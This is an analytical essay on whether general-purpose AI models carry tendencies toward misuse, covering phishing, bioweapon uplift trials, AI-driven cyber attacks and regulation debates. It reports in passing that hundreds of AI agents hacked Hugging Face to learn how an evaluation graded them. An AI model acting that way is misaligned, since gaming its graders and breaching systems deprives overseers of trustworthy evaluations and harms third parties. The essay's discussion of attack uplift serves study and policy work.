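Verbeek (2006) argues in *Materializing Morality* that using an artefact can change a person's aims, a claim missing from Klenk's account. Verbeek builds on the idea of a script, from the sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour. The shape and material of an artefact prompt certain actions, much as a film script tells actors what to do. A speed bump gets drivers to slow down, and a plastic cup encourages people to throw it away rather than wash it, as they would a porcelain one. Verbeek argues that artefacts generally make some actions more attractive and others less so, which he calls mediation. The starkest example is a gun, which may turn "express my anger" or "take revenge" into "kill that person".

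If a chatbot did something similar, it would have an inviting tendency. Suppose an employee furious with a manager asks it for help. The chatbot might suggest posting the manager's home address online, which could turn a grievance into harassment, or it might suggest a formal complaint, which could give the employee a harmless alternative to revenge. The chatbot has the same capabilities in both cases, and only its default behaviour differs. So mediation could reduce misuse as well as increase it, and Verbeek's account does not predict which will happen.

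Miller worries that such claims rest on how people experience a technology, and that their experiences differ. During about three years of military service in a non-combat role, Miller carried an M-16 rifle and felt no more dangerous than someone with "a heavy broomstick". Miller contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada felt like a superhero and knew he would fire the gun sooner or later if he kept carrying it.

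Miller asks which experience is more valid, but for misuse we don't need to choose. In the email service example, one person in a thousand attempted fraud. If the new writing model affected one more person in a thousand the way the gun affected Canada, attempts would double, even if it had no such effect on anyone else. Personal testimony could not detect so small a change. Detecting it would take experiments on users' intentions, or a count of attempts with and without the model.

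Chatbots also differ from most of Verbeek's examples. Verbeek stresses that a speed bump affects drivers through its physical presence, because it can damage a car, and not as a sign. A chatbot affects people mainly through what it writes, so evidence about speed bumps has little bearing on it. Evidence about persuasive people or advertisements is probably a better guide.

Verbeek also warns that designers often cannot predict how people will use a technology. The telephone and the typewriter began as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind. Even the intended use can have unforeseen effects, as when revolving doors designed to keep out draughts also kept out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek recommends that designers imagine a product's likely effects and consult users and pressure groups early, but accepts that they will still miss some effects. They would presumably miss even more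 with a general-purpose model, which has far more possible uses than a telephone.

### Where the verdicts differ

Applied to the imaginary chatbot, the five accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Fluent writing, which fraudsters also use | Offering reminders after a fake bank message |
|---|---|---|
| Kroes and van de Poel | No bad value, since nobody designed it for fraud | No bad value, unless the company later keeps it for fraudsters' sake |
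| Miller | The principle does not apply, because other uses justify the feature | A bad value, if nothing else reasonably justifies the offer in this setting |
| Heyndels | An unintended contribution to fraud, of unknown size | The same, and worse if the company should have noticed |
| Klenk | A bad value, to the degree that it makes fraud easier | A bad value, to the degree that it makes fraud easier |
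| Verbeek | A concern if easy writing leads more people to consider fraud | A concern if the offer makes wavering users persist |

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose a reliable study showed that the chatbot's fluency causes 50 extra frauds a year. Klenk could count this against the chatbot, while Kroes and van de Poel could accept the figure and still say that fluency embodies nothing bad. They would be disagreeing about when to attribute a value to an object. Kroes and van de Poel's test and Miller's are more helpful for deciding whether the makers deserve blame. Klenk and Verbeek are more helpful for working out how much misuse a model adds, because they at least identify things that someone could measure.

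### Claims about whole technologies

Some writers go further and claim that a whole kind of technology leans in one direction. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay makes this claim and a narrower one that is easily confused with it, namely that a community can settle a political question through the design of a particular object. The famous example is Robert Moses's low bridges. Winner took his evidence about Moses's motives from a biography by Robert Caro, and Heyndels notes that Bernward Joerges later challenged that evidence. If Joerges is right, the bridges are no longer a good illustration of racist intent, but a bridge that is too low for buses will still stop them, whatever its builder wanted.

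Winner's other claim is that some technologies are inherently political, because they require a particular kind of authority. The clearest case is the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that any society that has one must keep it under a strict chain of command. The dispute about Moses does not affect this claim, since engineers could have built higher bridges. Winner also quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who feared that nuclear power would lead to authoritarian government and thought solar power "more compatible" with freedom and equality, which is a much weaker claim than saying that solar power requires them.

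The stronger claim applies to general-purpose models only if no society could live with them without a certain form of control. Open-weight models seem to be evidence against this, because people already run them without anyone's permission. A follower of Winner could reply that those models are not dangerous enough yet, and that if a model let any user kill thousands of people, governments might have to guard it as they guard bombs. That may be true, but the argument depends on a very strong enabling tendency, which someone would have to establish first.

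The philosopher Luciano Floridi's double-charge thesis holds that the good charge of digital technologies far outweighs the evil one. To apply this to a general-purpose model, a defender of the thesis would have to explain what the charge is, apart from the balance of good and bad uses. If it is only that balance, the thesis is a forecast and needs figures for both. The defender would also have to say which version carries the charge, since one company may offer the model with strict refusals and another with none. Even a model with an overwhelmingly good charge could cause, say, 150 frauds that a different default would have prevented.

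*AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, a 2026 essay by Bächle and Bareis, attributes "a particularly harmful and violent potential" to digital, networked and AI-enabled technologies. Bächle and Bareis also accept that these technologies can benefit medicine, research and education, which would make AI dual use in the sense common in research ethics, that it can be used for both good and harm. Their title makes more sense if "dual use" refers to the distinction between civil and military technology. They think this distinction has disappeared, because systems that translate or organise deliveries can also identify targets.

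One reason Bächle and Bareis give is universality. People can use AI for many purposes, not all of them predictable, and armed forces have already taken advantage of this. But hospitals can too. To show that universality favours violent uses, and doesn't just make them possible, they would need evidence that it helps violent uses more than peaceful ones.

Bächle and Bareis's other argument, about autonomy, is more promising. Machines can divide an attack into steps that no longer need a human, such as identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy. Tollon makes the related point that killing from a distance with drones avoids two traditional obstacles in war, soldiers' fear of dying and their reluctance to kill. If that leads armies to attack more often, drones have an inviting tendency as well as an enabling one. However, both arguments are about weapons, and a general-purpose model would be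 only one part of such a weapon. Bächle and Bareis would have to show that the model makes attacks more frequent or more successful than older software would. They would also have to keep to what existing systems can do. Bareis and Bächle (2025) earlier described the subject, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, as "a hybrid space of fact and fiction".

Grasso (2026), in *Upstream Dual-Use*, suggests a more limited hypothesis, that the dual-use problem begins before anyone deploys a model. Choices about design, data and validation make the model seem authoritative, so institutions rely on it and responsibility shifts away from the people in charge. Much of the resulting harm would not be misuse, because it needs no malicious user. But the hypothesis attributes the problem to choices that developers could make differently, whereas calling AI "inherently" violent implies that no such choice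 would help. If violent or fraudulent uses fell sharply when a company changed its training data or defaults, that would be good evidence that the earlier version had a use tendency and that AI is not violent by nature.

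## Whether misuse can be judged from the model or only from its context

A company that wants to reduce fraud by changing its model must tell fraudulent uses from honest ones, but the text is often the same in both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety therefore depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Others reply that developers can judge and reduce some risks in the model itself.

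The dispute is hard to follow because it mixes three claims: that models have no use tendencies, that they may have them but nobody can measure them without knowing who uses the model and what defences those people face, and that the model is the wrong place to intervene. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. If a writing model doubled the number of frauds but banks could stop them cheaply, the model would have a measurable tendency towards fraud, but the banks would still be the best place to act. Nobody needs to measure how often people ask for sexual images of children before deciding that a model should refuse to make them.

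### The phishing email

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful attachment or typing a password into a fake website. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information, but they doubt that developers can train models to refuse. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as ordinary work emails often do. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

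Other kinds of misuse can also be hard to identify from the request alone. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* makes this point about reviews, since a spammer and a real customer may ask for help in the same words. A propagandist may not need to ask for anything false. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story, then add misleading context.

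A company could give the model more context, such as the user's messages and search history. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The extra data might help the model judge what a user intends, but hackers could steal it. Giving the model this data would also break the basic security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs.

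The phishing argument is strong for a single email but weaker for longer jobs. The 2025 essay describes an attacker who scans social media for targets, writes to them and then uses the passwords they give away to exploit their accounts. It argues that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and that only the attacker's own code connects them. But it is hard to think of many innocent reasons to log in with stolen passwords. If a single AI agent runs the whole attack, it also handles the list of targets, the email and the fake website together. Attackers could split the work between several accounts, or pretend to be testing a client's security, but this takes effort and some would do it badly.

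A provider can also look at more than one request. Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than refusing it at the time, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with a known attack.

The phishing example shows that it is often impossible to tell from a single output whether a model is being misused, and that refusals are a poor defence against such fraud. Models may still have use tendencies. If a model writes good phishing emails and nobody can filter out the requests for them, fraudsters can rely on it, which is a reason to expect an enabling tendency.

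### "Regulate usage, not development"

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, comes closer to saying that models have no tendencies. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) describes models as mathematical functions that turn one set of numbers into another and "don't do anything themselves". They become useful only when someone connects them to a system that can act. Howard reasons that since a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it, developing one cannot be harmful.

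An unused model harms nobody, just as a bottle of poison on a shelf harms nobody, but a use tendency concerns what happens once people use the model. The line between development and use has also become harder to draw. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026 to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This was not misuse, because no user intended the harm. Howard could say that OpenAI was using the agents by then, but a rule about usage would then cover part of a developer's own testing.

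Howard's case for regulating usage does not depend on this premise, because Howard's main worry is about power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. If governments demanded such a guarantee, companies would have to keep their models private and offer the public only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access would have a huge advantage, and others would steal models or spend about $100 million to train their own. Howard would rather regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure chemical laboratories and DNA printers.

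This is a serious argument against intervening at the model, and it would hold even if models strongly favoured some uses. But it applies to requiring a guarantee of safety, and most safety rules require less than that. Building codes, for example, make fires rarer but don't guarantee that no house will burn. Willison (2024) quotes Howard's further objection that, if developers were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create general-purpose tools. How much this matters would depend on what the law required of developers.

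Rules for applications work best when someone runs the application openly. A hospital that uses a model for diagnosis is easy to find and has a regulator. A fraud network will not apply for approval, and fraud is already illegal. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules on building models "will not change whether a criminal is held liable" for fraud. That is correct, but the number of frauds could still rise, especially if the criminals are in another country. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also asks for measures that go beyond regulating use, including protection against catastrophic cyber risks and a national standard for model transparency.

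The breadth of general-purpose models can also be an argument for regulating them directly. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that chasing them one at a time is a "losing game of whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). He concluded that some of the more extreme risks come irreducibly from the model. Howard and Harris are probably both right about the limits of the approach they criticise. Rules for models won't prevent every misuse and lists of applications won't cover every use, but either can still be worth having. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds enough problems with both approaches to suggest regulating the large developers themselves, much as American law regulates banks and insurers.

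### What a test of the model can measure

The claim that nobody can measure use tendencies without context is the best supported of the three. How often people attempt a harm and how often they succeed depend on who they are and the obstacles they face.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of bioweapons. They argue that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model that answers written questions about viruses very well might therefore add little to the danger from someone who cannot do laboratory work.

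But a property that depends on context can still be measured. A drug's effect depends on the patient, and researchers measure it by choosing patients and running a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor reason in much the same way about an OpenAI study that compared people who looked up biological threats using a language model with people who had only the internet. They approve of the comparison but in effect ask for a better test, because this one covered only a few hours of searching and a real attacker would also need a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

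They also want researchers to measure marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. With colleagues, they had found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but a substantial amount in non-consensual intimate images. That difference would make no sense if models had no use tendencies. (They have since become much more worried about hacking.)

Narayanan and Kapoor would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm before its release. They think asking whether people can misuse a model is pointless, because the answer is always yes. They think it would be more useful to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, such as automate an attack from the first scan of social media to the theft of data. Developers have little reason to look for this, because if they found that their model could run such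 an attack and had no way to prevent it, they would have to admit that they were releasing it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead the tests.

### Defending where attacks land

Their main proposal is to defend "attack surfaces", the places where attackers use a model's outputs. Against phishing, this means email scanners, lists of malicious links, browser warnings and staff training. Against bioweapons, it means checks on people who buy dangerous materials or order synthetic DNA. An email scanner can examine the link in an innocent-looking message, so it does not need to determine the intent of whoever asked a model to write it. It also works on emails that people write themselves.

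In the email service example, the writing model raised the number of successful frauds from 50 to 100. Suppose a scanner stops half of the frauds that would otherwise work. Then 50 succeed with the model, and 25 would have succeeded without it. If there is instead no scanner, but the model refuses every fraudster and they go back to writing their own messages, 50 also succeed.

The public is equally well off in both cases, although the model's excess harm is 25 with the scanner and zero with the refusals. So a model can have a clear use tendency even when the best defence lies outside the model. Using the scanner and the refusals together would cut successful frauds to 25.

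Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For instance, everyone has to change how they judge what they see because any video might now be fake. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this cost, but that the law has no way to make them. Some attacks are also difficult to intercept. A fraudster who spends weeks gaining someone's trust in private messages may never send a suspicious link, so the bank may be the last place to stop the payment.

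### Risks that makers can reduce in the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Deciding which takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had qualified their statement by allowing "a few exceptions" and denying that it was useless to align models, which here means training them to refuse harmful requests. The two sides disagree mainly about how many exceptions there are.

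The clearest exceptions are outputs that are harmful in nearly any context. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever the user does with it, so a model can refuse to generate one without any information about the context. Narayanan and Kapoor gave non-consensual intimate images as another example, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the image consented. They add that refusing all requests for nudes is a "worthwhile tradeoff", but that refusing all requests to write emails is hard to justify.

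That concession means that even when a model lacks context, whether it should refuse also depends on how much honest use the refusal would block and how much harm it would prevent. By this standard, Grok could have refused to sexualise photographs of real people, without having to check whether each of them had agreed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bioweapons allows another exception. It relies on the same information being available online, so a model that offers help few other sources can give might add a great deal. They would reply that most of a bioterrorist's questions concern ordinary biology, so a maker could be sure its model wouldn't help only if the model refused to discuss any bioengineering. But a maker may not need to be sure. It could block the few questions that matter most for a weapon, and still answer them for biologists who can prove who they are.

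In June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic put strict safeguards on its new model, Fable, and gave a small number of trusted organisations a version without them, called Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore get some of the context from who the customer was, rather than inferring it from the wording of each request. The safeguards still inconvenience honest users. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats how quickly Fable "seizes up" as a sign of how much Anthropic worries about bioterrorism.

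The makers of open-weight models cannot check their users in this way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers training data curation and audits with full access to the model the two most important ways to manage the risk from these models. Curation means leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It weakens the capability for everyone, so developers don't have to guess users' intentions. But this also means it can do little about phishing, because any model that writes good emails can write fraudulent ones. It seems more promising for specialised knowledge that most users would never miss, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

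### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their 2025 essay argues that nonproliferation is nearly unenforceable, and that a country relying on it would be badly exposed if someone leaked or copied a powerful model.

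The journalist Derek Thompson praised that essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) contrasts the essay with the view that AI will soon improve itself and develop capabilities that strain laws and governments. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to them, Thompson thinks that AI's dangers are unpredictable even to its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary measures, including bans on releasing some products. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. They do not rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them.

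Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that nonproliferation would not last. Nuclear controls work, as far as they do, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they put the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones at a few months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. They point out that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that these tools came to be used mainly for defence even though anyone could download them. They add that the transition to a networked world was not painless, since 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites.

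A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. So their argument is mainly against relying on restrictions alone. They also assume that people who cannot use one model will turn to another, which may be true of a spy agency but not of someone who is only curious.

The following month, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed an unusually blunt restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this a licensing regime, but "not the one anyone asked for". The government had removed the controls by 2 July, when Kahn (2026) wrote *Anthropic's Fable model is back*. The order came from the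 executive and cut off honest customers along with any dangerous ones, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had feared. The ban was too brief to show whether such a measure reduces misuse.

Many of the objections were about side effects. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that controls on models could divert money and political attention from better cyber defences, and leave power with a few companies and agencies. In July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter organised by Microsoft in favour of open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them too. Some of these companies have money at stake, but their objections could be sound even if Fable had a strong tendency towards hacking,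 because they are reasons for intervening somewhere else.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, disputes whether outside defences would be enough. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it quotes the phishing passage from the 2025 essay and accepts that such defences might work indefinitely if AI stayed at a modest level, but it expects them to fail against much more capable AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password is enough against every attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, against which nothing is enough.

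The AI Futures Project is thinking mostly of an AI that is itself hostile, which would not be misuse. Its argument would apply to misuse only if a model made ordinary criminals capable enough to get past defences designed for them. The comparison with Mossad cannot establish whether any model does this, because that depends on the effects of the model's capabilities.

On hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan have moved closer to their critics' view. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws automatically tend to favour defenders. By September 2026, they thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attack and defence. They called cyberoffence an urgent risk and admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it. They therefore think a capability may come to favour a harmful use, given the state of the world's defences, although the title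 of their 2024 essay might suggest that they think models have no use tendencies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still want most of the new effort to go into resilience. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, called for a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part and resilience is central. This is close to O'Keefe's position, but it doesn't settle which defence suits which harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* advises policymakers to identify the harm as precisely as they can, and then the actor best placed to prevent it. For phishing, that may well be the email provider. For sexual images of children, it is more likely to be the model's maker, and for a synthetic virus it could be both the maker and the company that sells the DNA.

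## Whether a model's capabilities make harmful uses easier

In the formula for excess harm, an enabling tendency is a gap between s₁, the chance of success with the model, and s₀, the chance without it. A model's high score on a hard test is weak evidence of this gap, because users may not know what to ask the model or may be able to do the task without it. Researchers in biology have measured the gap directly through experiments with human participants, while the evidence in computer security comes mainly from tests of models and reports of attacks.

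### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares how well people do the same task with and without a model. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the people they worry might misuse a model, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Ideally, whoever marks the results does not know which group produced them. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more capable than those who don't, and in a simple comparison the effect of those traits could be mistaken for the effect of the chatbot.

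The two groups' success rates are estimates of s₁ and s₀ for that task. The study can't estimate a, the share of people who try, because the researchers ask everyone to try. It also leaves out many obstacles that real criminals face, such as buying materials without attracting attention. And because the control group usually has no AI, the study measures what AI adds to a search engine, not what one company's model adds when its rivals' models are available.

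A model's effect is also harder to measure when the task is difficult. If only one person in twenty can do the task unaided, about four people in a control group of 75 will succeed, so a few lucky or unlucky participants can hide a large effect.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. A random half could use the latest large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic,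 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the rest had only the internet.

The researchers chose in advance, as their main measure, the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. So few people succeeded that this result doesn't show whether the models made a difference. The data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that roughly 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

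Other measures slightly favoured the models. Among people with models, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, one of the central tasks, compared with 55% of people without. The model group also finished it about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it uses much more of the data. Mid-2025 models most likely helped a little.

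### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested models from the same period in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found a much larger effect on problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between doing tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer problem each, either with or without models. The problems came from eight benchmarks, or standard test sets, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

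Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, though those with access still got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the novices' accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with models as without.

| What the novices attempted | Internet only | Models and internet |
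|---|---|---|
| Three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, one of the three (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | over 17% |
| Practical virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |

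The laboratory figures are the share of people who succeeded, and the others are average scores.

Novices using models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models or ask colleagues, which makes the result less impressive. Still, it suggests that a lack of expertise is no longer much of a barrier to answering questions of this type.

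### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably that a model can do a computer-based problem by itself. On a molecular biology benchmark, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so copying the answer was often a good strategy. A novice in a laboratory can follow a model's instructions but still has to keep the cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because they needed to see how someone handles the equipment.

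Novices also have trouble noticing bad advice. Hong and colleagues report that models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Participants with access to models asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, they became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group, who could not try the models, became more confident that models would have helped them.

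Some of Zhang's participants had experience testing language models, whereas Hong's had a four-hour training course. More practice might therefore have improved Hong's laboratory results, although participants who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them lightly. Safeguards do not explain the gap, because Hong's participants used models without the usual filters and about 90% of Zhang's gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards.

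In the last row of the table, the models' advantage disappears. The participants already had the main scientific paper on the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. A flaw in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others. Still, it fits the view that models help novices mostly by finding and explaining what experts have already written. The same pattern would follow if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that information is the easy part of making a bioweapon.

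Both studies tested models that are well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because specialised biology models now make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using models. Their study also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to assemble, and let them attempt the tasks separately instead of as one project. The result could therefore be too low for today's models and too high for an attacker without a laboratory.

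### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Hacking consists largely of running software and, unlike laboratory work, requires no manual skill, so a model that can write and run code can carry out most of an attack. A test of the model alone is therefore better evidence about hacking than about laboratory work, even though the test has no control group.

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash or take control of the program. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in both skills and gave only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers the public evidence for each skill separately.

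Epoch AI found a clear jump in models' ability to exploit software flaws. Its index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview scored about as well as the trend since early 2025 predicted for a model released seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

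The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's real advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

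More recent models can carry out whole attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had given the network stronger security than its earlier simulations and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Nobody ran the test on novices with a search engine, but it is safe to assume they would have done much worse.

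AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that the benefit from such models might depend on how well people direct them and check their work. If so, skilled hackers would gain more than beginners. AISI's December result suggests that the user's skill is becoming less important, at least on simulated networks.

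### Attacks that are cheaper but not new

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on 24 November 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine cheap open models, or access to other models bought from illegal resellers, with software designed to test an organisation's defences. The resulting agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

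However, the NCSC found that the AI agents exploit no new weaknesses and offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

A model can make an existing attack easier by letting someone try it more times. Suppose a criminal tries to break into companies with a method that works 1% of the time. If each attempt is independent of the others, ten attempts give the criminal about a 10% chance of getting into at least one company. If an agent makes it possible for the same criminal to make a hundred attempts, the chance rises to about 63%. This increases s, the chance that this person succeeds, more than sixfold, although the method is no better than before.

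The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but probably not to change their goals much. It therefore predicts an enabling tendency without an inviting one. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, which is close to what it reported in November.

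AI-assisted attacks can increase without harm increasing, because some of these criminals would have attacked anyway with older tools. Three weeks before the November report, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were discovering. The NCSC's report is good evidence that attacks have become easier to carry out, but weaker evidence about how many more of them succeed.

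The agency's tone changed within a week. On 1 December, after AISI published its test results, the agency issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This is compatible with its earlier message, which was about tools that criminals already use, because the new one was about models that few people can use without safeguards. The earlier message would become out of date if criminals obtained models that capable.

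### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview for this purpose. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls it a differential access programme, meaning that some organisations get a capability before others. Project Glasswing gave early access to a few major technology companies whose software many people rely on.

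Epoch AI collected reports from some of these companies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that advanced models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security) in under three weeks. These companies were Anthropic's partners, which may have made their reports more favourable, but software makers in general are also fixing far more flaws than before. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed over a thousand flaws in one month.

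Formal verification can rule out flaws that testing might miss, because a tester can never try every input. A formal proof shows mathematically that a particular kind of failure cannot happen on any input the proof covers, and another program checks each step. Until recently, this took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the proofs apply to compiled code, the version that a computer runs.

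Unlike finding one more bug, these proofs could permanently take some opportunities away from attackers. But each proof covers only what someone stated precisely enough to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and how to describe the program. They have an interest in saying so because they work for a company that offers verification, but they are right. For example, a library could be proven never to corrupt a computer's memory and still send a customer's data to the wrong person.

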